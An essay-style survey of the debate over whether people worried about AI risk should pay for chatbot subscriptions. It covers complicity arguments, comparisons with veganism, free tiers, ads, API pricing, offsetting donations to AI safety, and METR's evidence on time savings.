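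Alexander's verdict relies on the rule about broken norms, which he had already found unsatisfactory. Under the combined rule, an ordinary subscription is harder to excuse. Ukraine needs an army because its enemy has one, but a person who plans a holiday without ChatGPT isn't endangered by people who plan theirs with it. They are more like Alexander the blogger, who can be honest without inevitably losing to dishonest rivals. He decides that even losing 10% of his subscriptions to those rivals wouldn't excuse dishonesty. A freelance programmer whose competitors all use Claude could lose much more than 10%, and has a better excuse. So does a person who backs one company to stop a worse one from winning, which is the case Alexander mostly had in mind.

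One of his readers suggested applying the test to policies instead of single acts. A country could have a policy of disarming when others will disarm too and never being the first to escalate. Similarly, a subscriber could plan to cancel once enough other people agreed to do the same. Brendan Long, who defended ordinary subscriptions on LessWrong, seems to hold something like this view. He said he might feel differently if he belonged to a coalition big enough for its boycott to be noticed. Someone with that policy can pay today with a clear conscience, but has to join a large enough boycott if one forms.

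TFD (2026) made a different objection to Alexander in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*. Nobody would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies, so any moral bar on support must depend on the harm a company is likely to do. TFD argues that it also depends on what the supporter believes about that harm. On this view, someone who gives money to a dangerous company while sincerely thinking it safe is mistaken but hasn't crossed a moral line.

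If that's right, the same subscription could be wrong for someone who expects AI to kill everyone and fine for a neighbour who has never thought about it. We judge other sales the same way, though it can seem to penalise people for thinking about the risk. A shopkeeper who sells a man a kitchen knife has done nothing wrong unless she has reason to think he will stab someone. The opening post of the 2024 thread *Cancelling GPT subscription* argues along these lines. It says most people don't hold the assumptions that would make them care about paying OpenAI, but "we have them, and we should act on them."

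### Customers and employees

nem, who asked LessWrong *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, worried about being "a raindrop in a dangerous flood." Moral philosophers have worried about raindrops for a long time. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which thousands of airmen took part and no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz argued that each of them was accountable for it anyway, because each had intentionally taken part in a shared plan.

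On that account, an engineer at OpenAI can't excuse their work by saying the company would otherwise have hired somebody else. It's much less clear that a subscriber is taking part in the company's work. They want help with a spreadsheet and may hope that OpenAI never builds anything more powerful. They give the company money knowing roughly what it's for, but they don't share the company's aim. Most people also pay taxes that fund things they think are wrong, although they can't stop paying taxes the way they can cancel a subscription.

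The harshest accusations of complicity have mostly been aimed at employees. In November 2025 the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a large grantmaking organisation for Anthropic. Holly Elmore, the founder of Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, responded with one word, "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Foom magazine's introduction to an interview with her. Carlsmith had written that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. By TFD's test, his beliefs would make a bar apply to him.

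Elmore went further in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, her farewell to the EA Forum. She told its users they should all be ashamed of their complicity, and said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab. She also called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. One reader, who had given $30,000 to PauseAI partly because of her earlier posts, thought it was a bad idea to write off people like them. Another thought she was criticising people who put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% or more but still took a salary from the labs, or were friendly with those who did.

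Subscriptions didn't come up. Someone who objects to being friendly with lab employees would presumably object to paying the lab too, but a subscriber contributes much less than an employee does. An employee gives the company a large part of their working life, while a subscriber on the standard plan gives it $240 a year.

Outside the forums, some people apply the idea of complicity to ordinary users. In *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), an academic argued that it's unethical to add to the industry's power because the industry uses that power to cause harm. The harm the academic had in mind was companies pushing "unguarded slop" into every tool, rather than extinction. The argument came from William J. Bowman's *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026). Bowman sympathises with the view that something is ethically wrong, but has little patience with the usual complaints about electricity, copyright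 and jobs, because in Bowman's view the details always turn out to be more complicated.

The argument from power fits existential risk well, because a rich company can lobby against laws that would restrain it. But the argument depends partly on effects, and $20 adds very little to a company's power. To answer this objection, someone who refuses to pay has to say that contributing is wrong in itself, however small the contribution.

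A commenter in the 2024 cancellation thread pointed out that a person who cancels still funds OpenAI indirectly, because thousands of people in the supply chains of everything we buy have subscriptions of their own. The commenter had worked on climate change and thought that the people who do most to fight it still fly and buy plastic. As a compromise, they suggested using GPT for work but not for entertainment. They admitted that they might be biased, because they had once tried to give up fossil fuels completely and had since "moderated/rationalized" their views.

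Nobody can avoid funding OpenAI altogether, because some of the businesses they buy from will pay for its products. That doesn't make it pointless to refuse to pay OpenAI directly, just as it isn't pointless for a vegan to refuse meat even though the driver who delivers their vegetables may buy it. Most people feel more responsible for what they buy themselves than for what their suppliers buy.

### The comparison with vegans

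The comparison has spread well beyond people who worry about extinction. A copy of Wikipedia's article on *AI veganism* describes people who say that training AI on data taken without consent is like the treatment of farm animals. Some also think AI, like meat, is bad for the people who consume it. Others who avoid AI dislike the label. People have eaten meat for thousands of years, but hardly anyone had used AI products like these before 2022, so calling someone an AI vegan can make turning them down sound extreme.

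One commenter in the cancellation thread said that killing a sentient animal, or eating its flesh, is arguably wrong in itself, whereas paying for AI matters only through its effect on the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has to die for a chatbot to answer a question. If paying is wrong only because of its effect on that risk, a person who offsets the effect has nothing to feel guilty about. The example of the speeding restaurant owner is a reason to doubt this. Nobody has to die for his deliveries either, but some customers would still refuse to have anything to do with him.

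A vegetarian in nem's thread made a similar distinction. They had avoided meat for decades on the principle of not contributing to harm, and didn't much care whether it had affected the supply chain. They thought AI was different because "a moral stance means nothing in a world where we lose." They called vegetarianism an "Aristotelian" matter, meaning it concerns what sort of person to be, and called reducing existential risk "a cold calculation."

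That line doesn't show that the vegetarian should pay. If one payment has almost no effect on whether humanity survives, then neither does one refusal, so the effect on survival gives them little reason to choose either. They can decide on principle without making anyone less safe. The line does apply to someone whose refusal would get in the way of preventing a catastrophe, such as a safety researcher who needs the best model for an experiment. Morality may also still matter when everyone is about to die. Passengers on a sinking ship can behave well or badly even if none of them will survive.

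Vegans also hope to influence other people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is vegan, thinks refusing to pay for AI is a weaker signal than refusing to eat animals. Yanni Kyriacos adds that a subscription is a private purchase, and that years of veganism seem to have persuaded nobody.

Kyriacos is surely right about privacy. People who eat with vegans notice without being told, but nobody can see that you don't have a ChatGPT account unless you tell them. Half measures are even harder to notice. *Using older AI models as a form of boycott* was posted by someone who sympathised with PauseAI and wanted to use only old versions of ChatGPT, so as not to add to demand for new ones. An onlooker would just see someone using ChatGPT. One LessWrong user planned to take advantage of the privacy by hiding any AI use from everybody except people worried enough to vote to shut the field down,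 so as not to add to AI's reputation for being useful.

The claim that veganism has persuaded nobody is weaker, because people rarely say that a friend's example changed their diet, and the change may take years. Still, a vegan whose friends keep ordering steak after a decade has some evidence for the claim. Not paying for AI should be even less persuasive, since other people don't see it.

### Whether people listen to those who abstain

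Decent evidence from other fields supports Nick Laing's integrity argument, that warnings carry more weight from someone who has given something up. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied volunteers who promoted home solar panels in 58 American towns. Those who had bought panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't. The keenest volunteers may have been more likely both to buy panels and to recruit well, but online experiments had similar results. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber reported in 2016 that people found climate researchers less credible when they learned the researchers had large carbon footprints.

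Those volunteers were asking people to do what they had done themselves. Many people who worry about AI are asking for something else, such as a treaty or a law. They can consistently campaign for a pause in AI development while paying for ChatGPT, just as someone can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. It is much more awkward for a subscriber to tell other people to cancel.

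But listeners don't always reason so carefully. They may wonder why someone who really thought a company might kill their children would give it money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that extinction warnings can also advertise how powerful the technology is. People mainly suspect the companies of this, but they could easily come to suspect an enthusiastic customer on a $200 plan who warns about extinction. It's harder to suspect someone who has never bought the product.

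Critics of AI companies may seem less hypocritical if they admit to subscribing. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites largely because condemning something seems to imply that you don't do it. When the person admitted to doing it, people no longer thought badly of them. When Laing suggested a boycott of ChatGPT in *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt* (February 2026), he disclosed that his organisation had received free credits from OpenAI and still used its model in a clinical decision tool. Commenters argued about the boycott but did not challenge the disclosure, though EA Forum readers are probably more forgiving of a declared conflict of interest than most audiences.

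Accusations of hypocrisy also come from people who use AI. In August 2026 the British broadcaster Natasha Devon complained on her radio show about AI, which she fears will cause mass unemployment and surveillance. In *My Week*, Devon (2026) joked that a thousand bots then told her she couldn't be concerned about AI unless she was vegan. By that standard, hardly anyone could criticise anything. Critics who use AI sometimes answer such attacks by mentioning Mister Gotcha, a cartoon character who responds to every complaint about society by pointing out that the complainer takes part in it. That is a good answer for an employee whose boss insists on Copilot, but a weaker one for someone who could easily cancel a personal subscription.

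People who abstain hear the opposite complaint, that they only want to feel righteous. Big Medium quotes a writer who asks whether they are trying to save their immortal souls, and who suggests that the stakes are low either way, since someone who declines to use AI may just have to work a bit harder than their peers. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, is far more worried about AI but tells those who hate it that they can't boycott it out of existence. Neither point does much to answer Alexei, who would abstain whether or not it achieved anything.

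Subscribers have their own reasons to want paying to be acceptable. One self-described AI obsessive on LessWrong had received so many complaints about using AI that they felt they had to either stop or write a moral defence of it. They expected to lose their job and strain their marriage if they stopped, so they knew before writing the defence that it had to justify their AI use and "support the weight of my entire life."

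## Free tiers, pay-per-use access and offsetting donations

People who are uneasy about paying for chatbots but don't want to give them up have found several compromises. Some use only the free version, some pay by the question instead of by the month, and some look for a model whose developer gets no money from their use. Others pay for the $20 monthly subscription and also donate to AI safety.

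### Using ChatGPT for free

The free tier seems the easiest way to use a model without supporting the company behind it, because the company has to run its computers for you and gets no subscription in return. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer, relied on free tiers in 2024. That June, another LessWrong user, who had cancelled a ChatGPT subscription in protest at OpenAI's conduct, found the free version good enough but had little idea how long that would last.

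Ryan Greenblatt warned that free services may train on their users' data. The opening post of *Cancelling GPT subscription* told readers to avoid the free version too, because their data might be worth even more to OpenAI than the fee. In a comment on Jeffrey Ladish's post about offsets, TheoC was surprised that so few people on the EA Forum objected to using ChatGPT at all. TheoC thought that using it supplies training data and encourages investment even if the user pays nothing.

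An ordinary person's chats are unlikely to be worth more than the fee. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If each of the other 1.1 billion users' chats were worth $240 a year, the total would be $264 billion, more than three times OpenAI's total spending. Chats from a specialist who corrects the model's mistakes may be worth far more than the average user's. But people have been able to turn off training in ChatGPT's settings since 2023, and paying doesn't turn it off for them, because OpenAI has also trained on individual subscribers' chats by default.

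The effect on investors is harder to work out. In February 2026 Andreas Jessen, who had no subscription, asked in a comment on *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt* whether he should also stop using the free tier. Leaving would save OpenAI some computing power, but it might also make investors lose confidence. Nick Laing guessed that even a little damage to OpenAI's reputation with investors would outweigh the savings. Michael Dickens was unsure but leaned the same way. He thought free users reduced OpenAI's profit but helped it raise money by increasing its usage numbers, and that raising money mattered more to the company than profit at the time. Ebenezer Dukakis replied that free users also lower the share of users who pay, which could make raising money harder.

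Both effects are real, and in the simplest case they cancel exactly. Suppose investors multiply the number of weekly users by the share who pay:

1.2 billion × 8.33% ≈ 100 million subscribers

One more free user raises the number of users and lowers the paying share in the same proportion, so the answer is still 100 million. Investors should therefore care about an extra free user only if they expect that person to pay later or bring in money some other way. Some free users do become subscribers, which supports Dickens. But OpenAI now wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). If that's right, having many free users is worth less to the company than it was when Dickens wrote.

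### What advertising changes

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to people on the free tier and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes them as sponsored links at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI chooses each ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads. Someone researching recipes, for example, might get an ad for meal kits. OpenAI says advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

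Free users now bring in some money through ads. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though a rate measured just after a shopping holiday may not last.

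Spread over 1.1 billion free users, $2 billion is about $1.80 a year each, and $3 billion is about $2.70. Either way, the average free user brings in roughly 1% of what a $20-a-month subscriber pays. Revenue probably varies widely between users, since an American comparing mortgages is worth more to advertisers than a student in Lagos asking about chemistry. But even a user worth ten times the average would bring in only about a tenth of what a subscriber pays.

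A subscriber who moves to the free tier still takes away nearly all the money they were giving OpenAI, even if they see ads. Advertising matters more to people who never paid and thought their free use cost the company a little money. Dukakis suggested blocking the ads, so that free users add costs without adding revenue. He thought the important thing was to avoid whatever earns OpenAI money, which doesn't have to mean avoiding everything it offers.

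In the June 2024 LessWrong thread, someone had heard that OpenAI sometimes served requests at a loss, and wondered what that meant for a boycott. Another commenter answered that the loss made no difference, because OpenAI wouldn't serve those requests unless it gained from them overall. The only exception, the commenter said, was a user who understood OpenAI's business much better than OpenAI did and could make sure to send only requests that were a true net loss.

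That is a good argument about free users as a group but a weaker one about any particular free user. A restaurant presumably makes money by offering free bread, because most people who eat it also order dinner, but it loses money on someone who eats the bread and leaves. A free user who blocks the ads, turns off training, never subscribes and doesn't recommend ChatGPT to anyone is quite like that person. The loss is small, though, because OpenAI limits how much free users can use its better models. Most free users also talk about ChatGPT, and some eventually pay.

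### Paying by the question

For light users, the API can be much cheaper than a subscription. One commenter in the June 2024 thread recommended it for that reason. Another said it might suit a boycott very well, since users keep most of the model's benefit while OpenAI loses most of the value of having them as customers.

Companies price the API by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Suppose a model costs $5 for every million tokens it reads and $25 for every million it writes. (Real prices vary between models and change often.) A 500-word question with a 500-word answer then costs about 2 cents. Ten of those a day cost $6 a month, and the API stays cheaper than a $20 subscription up to about 33 a day. Questions in long conversations cost more, because the software usually resends the whole conversation with each new question.

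If answering the light user's 300 questions costs the company $3, it makes a $17 profit from a subscription but only $3 from the API. Using the API cuts the company's profit by more than 80%, which fits the commenter's claim.

The comparison reverses for heavy users. The small-business owner whose Claude output would have cost $2,422 at pay-per-use prices would have given Anthropic far more money by switching to the API. Somebody who uses a chatbot all day and wants to give its maker as little money as possible should probably keep the subscription.

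One reader of the thread kept ChatGPT Plus anyway, because the website could run code, read PDFs and make pictures. Others thought OpenAI's plain chat page for API customers was convenient enough. The API also partly addresses Greenblatt's worry about data, because since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on what API customers send unless they agree to it. But the API doesn't help someone who thinks paying OpenAI is wrong in itself, because they would still be paying it $6.

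### Open models and a chatbot run by a charity

People with a powerful enough computer can run an open-weight model at home, and others can rent access from a company that runs it for them. The choice of open models is still growing. Amazon released its first, Ergo, in early December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). A commenter in the 2024 cancellation thread preferred small companies such as Phind, which offered help with coding and could build on models like Meta's Llama. The commenter liked that such companies had no huge AI ambitions and simply made a useful product from what the big companies provided.

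Using a free open-weight model keeps the user's money away from the developer, but the developer may still gain a little. Companies may release these models to attract programmers, sell computing power or weaken a rival, and each new user helps slightly with that, much as a free user of ChatGPT does. Some people who worry about AI also dislike open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. That is a reason to oppose the release of such a model, but refusing to use it afterward doesn't undo the release.

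Watts wanted his money to do some good, so he suggested that an independent AI safety lab could run an open model such as Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. He would pay the lab the $15 to $25 a month that he might otherwise have paid an AI company. In 2026, Dukakis proposed a similar nonprofit rival to ChatGPT that would use open models and give its surplus to alignment research. "We can even call it OpenAI!" someone replied, since OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit. Watts had a similar but more serious worry that selling subscriptions might corrupt a safety lab over time.

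He also admitted that he didn't know the costs, and they look discouraging. A hundred customers at $20 a month would bring in $24,000 a year, which wouldn't pay one engineer to keep the site running. Ten thousand would bring in $2.4 million. If a tenth of that were left after paying for staff and computers, each customer would be giving $2 a month to safety. They could give more by renting the same model elsewhere for a few dollars and donating the rest of the $20. The nonprofit would mostly be selling convenience and a clear conscience, which fits Watts's own description of the selling point as "better vibes".

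The other problem is quality. Watts was betting that staying a little behind the best models would remain much cheaper than matching them, and that the gap often wouldn't matter. He thought that was true when he wrote, because plenty of mediocre AI companies offered products of similar quality. He recognised that the gap might widen if AI systems took over more of the work of improving AI, but found this worry too speculative. He is probably right about tasks like planning a holiday, but a researcher who needs the strongest model for an experiment can't use one that is nearly as good.

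One person who replied to Watts suggested a simpler approach, in which AI companies would add a checkbox letting customers direct all of the revenue from their subscriptions to safety research. The same person thought there was some small chance that Anthropic would do it. Watts said he would then pay $20 a month, though he guessed that only about 100 people would care.

The checkbox would probably not increase safety spending. If a company already plans to spend $100 million on safety, and customers who tick the box pay it $24,000, it can count their $24,000 towards the $100 million and spend the money this frees up on something else. Safety spending would rise only if the ticked subscriptions came to more than the planned budget, or if their number persuaded managers that customers wanted more safety work. A donation to an outside organisation avoids most of this problem.

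### Ladish's donations

In March 2023 Ladish expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over the next two years, and decided to donate the same amount, split equally between two organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he thought had a solid record of drawing attention to existential risk and urging AI companies to be less reckless. The other was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was working on regulation that might allow more time to solve the technical problems.

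Ladish thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly but wanted careful people to keep using its tools. He didn't claim that the donations made his payments harmless, but he thought an offset was much better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing about it, which is what people usually do. He also valued noticing his own contribution, because he thought a lot of harm comes from people who don't keep track of how their actions make things worse.

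His other reason was coordination. Publicly giving up money could show other people that he cared about the problem, which might make it easier for them to act together. He compared this to being vegan. But he wouldn't think less of people who paid for small amounts of AI without offsetting it.

His only principled reason for matching his spending dollar for dollar was that it was an obvious figure for people to settle on. He doubted that anyone could usefully calculate the right amount, but he was open to arguments. Dickens published his calculation two and a half years later.

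A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post questioned whether there was anything to offset. The commenter thought Ladish was treating a payment as a symbolic reward for a bad company, when in practice steady income from customers might make OpenAI less reckless by making it less dependent on venture investors with short horizons. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but OpenAI is now preparing to sell shares to the public, and the push for short-term revenue that PYMNTS describes suggests that income from customers can make a company impatient too.

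### Whether more money makes AI safer

Ladish himself raised a common objection to offsets, which is that people with a fixed budget for doing good should spend all of it wherever it does the most good. If paying for ChatGPT makes them feel they owe something, they can increase the budget, but they have no reason to spend the extra money on the problem they contributed to. A person who thinks malaria nets save the most lives should buy more nets.

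For many of the people in these threads, the objection makes no practical difference, because they already think AI safety is the best use of their money. It matters more whether their donation is new. Someone who gives $10,000 a year to AI safety can relabel $240 of it as an offset without making anybody safer. Dickens, who had given a lot to AI safety the year before, planned to avoid this by giving an extra $240 a year to offset his Claude subscription.

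TheoC objected instead that alignment research was short of ideas, talent and infrastructure more than money. An extra dollar for alignment research would therefore do little for safety, while one for OpenAI would help the company and make it easier for similar companies to raise capital. On this view, Ladish's donations were certainly too small. TheoC thought paying for ChatGPT Plus was likely to be very harmful unless the customer used it directly for alignment work.

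Nine minutes before TheoC wrote, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, had posted some evidence to the contrary. Ladish had guessed that GovAI wasn't badly short of money, and Garfinkel corrected him, calling it "funding constrained". He expected a lack of money to prevent improvements and hires that GovAI wanted to make over the next couple of years, and it hadn't yet secured enough even to continue at its current size. The head of a charity has an obvious interest in saying this, but his claim was specific, and it was believable because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, had collapsed four months earlier.

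The same disagreement came up in the 2024 cancellation thread. One commenter argued that Open Philanthropy, then the field's biggest funder, already paid for the best projects, so a small donor's money would go to work it had judged not good enough. The commenter also had the impression that safety projects needed people more than money, but said this could be totally wrong. Another commenter found that impression very counterintuitive, given how much more money goes into making AI capable than making it safe.

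Even if the pessimists are right about this, the main effect is to make offsetting more expensive. If a small donor's dollar does only a tenth as much good as the average dollar spent on safety, the central estimate for offsetting a $20 subscription rises from 36 cents a month to $3.60. Offsetting becomes impossible only if extra money does no good at all, which is unlikely for an organisation that can't afford the people it wants to hire.

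### Whether the sums are worth the thought

Peter Hartree thought Ladish had probably wasted his time, because if an hour of it was worth $500, such small amounts might not have been worth so much thought. At that rate, the whole $480 equals about 58 minutes of Ladish's time. David Reinstein replied that Ladish was thinking it through for other people's benefit as well as his own, and that if his time was so valuable, this might be because his insights were valuable, including on this question. Reinstein's argument is stronger, since at least one reader had been wondering whether it was ethical to have a ChatGPT Plus subscription and was glad to see someone offer a solution.

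Hartree's other criticism is more serious because it concerns the public signal that the donations send. If somebody told him they had made donations like these, he would first think that they had lost focus, and then worry that they thought it was a good idea to talk about ethical offsetting. A costly signal works only if the audience reads it as intended. Ladish hoped the donations would show people that the donor cared about the risk, but Hartree would take them as a sign that the donor was distracted from it.

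Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that keeping track of minor harms usually causes more stress than it's worth. He also suspected, though he said this was not an argument, that many people who reason this way mainly want to be good people who avoid causing harm, and work out afterwards why avoiding harm also does the most good.

That motive might be respectable. In a general EA Forum discussion of ethical offsets, JGWeissman defended spending a little money on them to avoid feeling guilty about small harms. The donor gets peace of mind and doesn't have to claim that this is the best way to help the world. Someone who would otherwise spend an evening worrying about their subscription might reasonably give away $20 and stop thinking about it. But a donation made for that purpose only has to be large enough to relieve the guilt, and that amount may have little to do with the size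 of the harm.

### One dollar a month or twenty

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project grading AI companies on safety, claimed in the June 2024 LessWrong thread that donating less than $1 a month to AI safety organisations would offset a ChatGPT subscription. He said he would happily press a button that gave OpenAI $20 and the Long-Term Future Fund $1. He held this belief strongly but didn't try to justify it there. Another reader suggested that people thinking of cancelling should give Stein-Perlman $100 instead, arguing that his work did far more to slow OpenAI down.

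*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Dickens, 2025) produced the average of 87 cents per dollar. Dickens decided to donate $1 for every $1 he spent on Claude, reasoning that his model wasn't precise and $1 was a round number. That is $20 a month, at least 20 times what Stein-Perlman thought necessary.

Both men would expect a donation of about $1 a month to be enough in a typical case. That is 5 cents per dollar of a $20 subscription, close to the median of 6 cents in Dickens's model. Dickens gives more because he wants to cover the average, which is much higher.

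Anyone who can easily afford it has a decent argument for rounding up as Dickens did. Giving too little leaves some of the harm in place, whereas any excess goes to AI safety, which the donor presumably supports anyway. The argument is weaker for a $200-a-month plan, where matching would cost $2,400 a year, or for anyone who would otherwise give the money to something better.

The larger donation also does more of what Ladish wanted. A donation of $1 a month could cancel the harm, but it wouldn't impress anyone, so it wouldn't work as a signal. Matching the subscription price doubles what the buyer pays, which a friend might notice. It also makes the buyer think about whether the tool is worth having. A commenter in the cancellation thread suggested that if ChatGPT isn't worth the combined price of the subscription and the offset, perhaps it isn't worth the harm. Almost every subscriber would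 keep paying at $21 a month, but some would cancel at $40.

If all 100 million of ChatGPT's paying subscribers gave $1 a month to AI safety, they would raise $1.2 billion a year. That is 12 to 40 times Dickens's estimate of the AI safety community's budget, and within the range he thought would cancel the whole industry's harm. If they all matched a $20 subscription, they would raise $24 billion, or at least 240 times the budget. The field couldn't find enough good people to spend that on, so TheoC's objection would be strong against everyone matching their subscription, but it is much weaker against one person doing so.

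### Whether an offset is an excuse

The person who started the cancellation thread thought offsets came dangerously close to an argument they had always disliked, that animal advocates can eat factory-farmed meat because it saves time they can spend helping animals, or because they donate to charities that save many more animals than they eat. The poster admitted that the naive maths works, but thought a slightly broader view of ethics would discourage such reasoning. The commenter who had suggested offsets replied that they also favoured them for meat, and that a suitable donation could more than reverse the effect of funding OpenAI.

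In *Doing Good Better* (2015), the philosopher William MacAskill gave a good reason to treat offsetting meat differently from offsetting carbon emissions. Someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and prevents another tonne from entering the air has harmed nobody, but someone who eats a chicken and saves two others has still harmed the first chicken. MacAskill compared offsetting meat to committing adultery and then paying to prevent someone else's.

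A ChatGPT subscription looks more like carbon emissions. It adds a tiny amount to a risk that everybody shares, and a donation to AI safety can reduce the same risk for the same people by a tiny amount. If the two amounts are equal, nobody is in more danger than before. But giving to MIRI doesn't help particular people who are harmed, such as the writers whose work Eugen Rochko says the companies stole.

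Offsets can still give people an excuse to keep paying when they would otherwise have stopped. If a donation exactly offsets the harm of a subscription, paying and donating leaves the world as safe as cancelling without donating. Cancelling and still donating would make it safer, but few people would do that, because the subscription is what prompted them to give. Dickens remained undecided about whether offsetting made sense. He thought there might be a rule against doing bad things even when you make up for them, or that people should just give to the most effective charity, but he decided he might as well donate the $240.

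Carbon offsets have a poor record, partly because some sellers have taken money to protect forests that nobody was going to cut down. Donations to AI safety are even harder to check, because nobody can measure how much risk a grant to MIRI or GovAI removed, as they can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide. The subscriber's $20 also reaches OpenAI every month, while safety research may take years to produce anything useful, and it has to do so before the AI systems it's meant to make safe are built.

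## The case from usefulness, and how paying became normal

Besides donating, people can make up for the harm of a subscription by using it for work that does more good than the payment does harm. People who work on AI safety often defend paying on these grounds. They argue that AI models help them get more done and teach them what AI can do, and that these benefits outweigh the small harm of the payment. They also argue that if only cautious people abstain, the side that wants caution gets weaker, because people who want to build AI quickly will use the models anyway.

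Jeffrey Ladish made this argument in March 2023, in the post announcing his donations. He had used ChatGPT and Claude for a few months and found them very useful for research and for understanding AI systems. GPT-4 impressed him even more. He thought it would be quite bad for the world if conscientious people who worried about AI refused to use these tools, because refusing would put them at a disadvantage in areas such as alignment and policy.

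Zach Stein-Perlman was blunter in June 2024. When someone announced on LessWrong that they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscription in protest, he replied that this kind of boycott generally hurts the user much more than it hurts the company's revenue or reputation. "Use the most powerful AI tools," he advised. He is almost certainly right about who loses more, but that only makes cancelling bad for the world if the user's loss also harms other people. If someone cancels and then spends longer on their tax return, the loss is mostly their own. Ladish was talking about people whose work might reduce the danger from AI, so a loss to them could harm others too.

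### The price in working hours

Michael Dickens estimated that offsetting the harm from each dollar paid to an AI company takes 87 cents in AI safety donations on average, with a median of 6 cents. Suppose a safety researcher's time costs their employer $75 an hour, or about $150,000 a year, and an hour of their work does about as much good as a $75 donation to AI safety. We can then convert both the price of a subscription and its harm into working time.

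| Per month | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 16 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Harm, at Dickens's median | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Harm, at Dickens's average | 14 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| Price plus harm, at the average | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

So even on the higher estimate, the $20 plan only has to save half an hour a month. The $200 plan has to save five hours, which is 3% of a full-time month. That's easy for someone who programs all day but hard for someone who mostly attends meetings.

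Buyers should compare each plan with the next cheapest option. A researcher who already has the $20 plan should upgrade only if the $200 plan would save at least another four and a half hours, and someone who never reaches the cheaper plan's limits would save no time by upgrading. Likewise, the $20 plan is worth buying only if it saves at least half an hour more than the free tier.

Paying is easier to justify if safety work is short of people rather than money. TheoC thought it was, and objected to Ladish's offsetting donations for that reason. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research ideas than researchers to pursue them. If an hour is worth $500, the figure Peter Hartree used for Ladish's time, the $200 plan has to save only 24 minutes to cover its price. The shortage TheoC described is therefore quite a good reason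 for safety researchers to pay.

All of this depends on how many hours the tool really saves, and people have disagreed about that from the start.

### Wrong nine times out of ten

In May 2024, bhauth, who writes about engineering on LessWrong, reported that models were wrong more than 90% of the time on hard technical questions. Joseph Miller, another user, showed a model deriving a result for him.

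Both experiences could have been typical. If a question would take three hours to answer without help, a model that is right 10% of the time saves 18 minutes on average, before counting the time it takes to check the answer. That makes it worth asking if checking takes five minutes, but not if it takes an hour. People can often check a derivation line by line much faster than they could have found it, whereas checking a claim about why some industrial process is uneconomic may take nearly as long as working it out from scratch. The 90% failure rate also depends on what people ask. An expert who asks a model only the questions they couldn't answer themselves will see it fail a lot.

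The models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* mentions progress on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and Claude's work on protein design. Someone who tried the models in May 2024 and cancelled because they found them useless for difficult work would have been acting sensibly, but they would be badly misinformed now if they had never looked again.

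### How much time the tools save now

Some of the best evidence on how useful AI is comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Early in 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked.

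The two answers differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Anthropic reports that its alignment and safety teams use Claude to build visualisations of their data. Some of those may be valuable, but time saved on a chart that nobody needed shouldn't count towards the five hours.

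A gain of 1.4 times means that a month's work would have taken 67 more hours without AI. If people exaggerated that tenfold, the saving would still be nearly seven hours, enough to justify the $200 plan. But they might have been wrong by more than that. In METR's experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when their tasks had taken 19% longer. An error of that size, about 40 percentage points, would wipe out a gain of 1.4 times.

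The tools are much better now than they were in early 2025, and METR finds experiments like that one increasingly expensive to run because people lose so much by working without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a cheaper method, analyzing 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did in January with Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs code by itself for minutes or hours at a time. Another model made a rough estimate of how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By that estimate, the staff finished these tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast.

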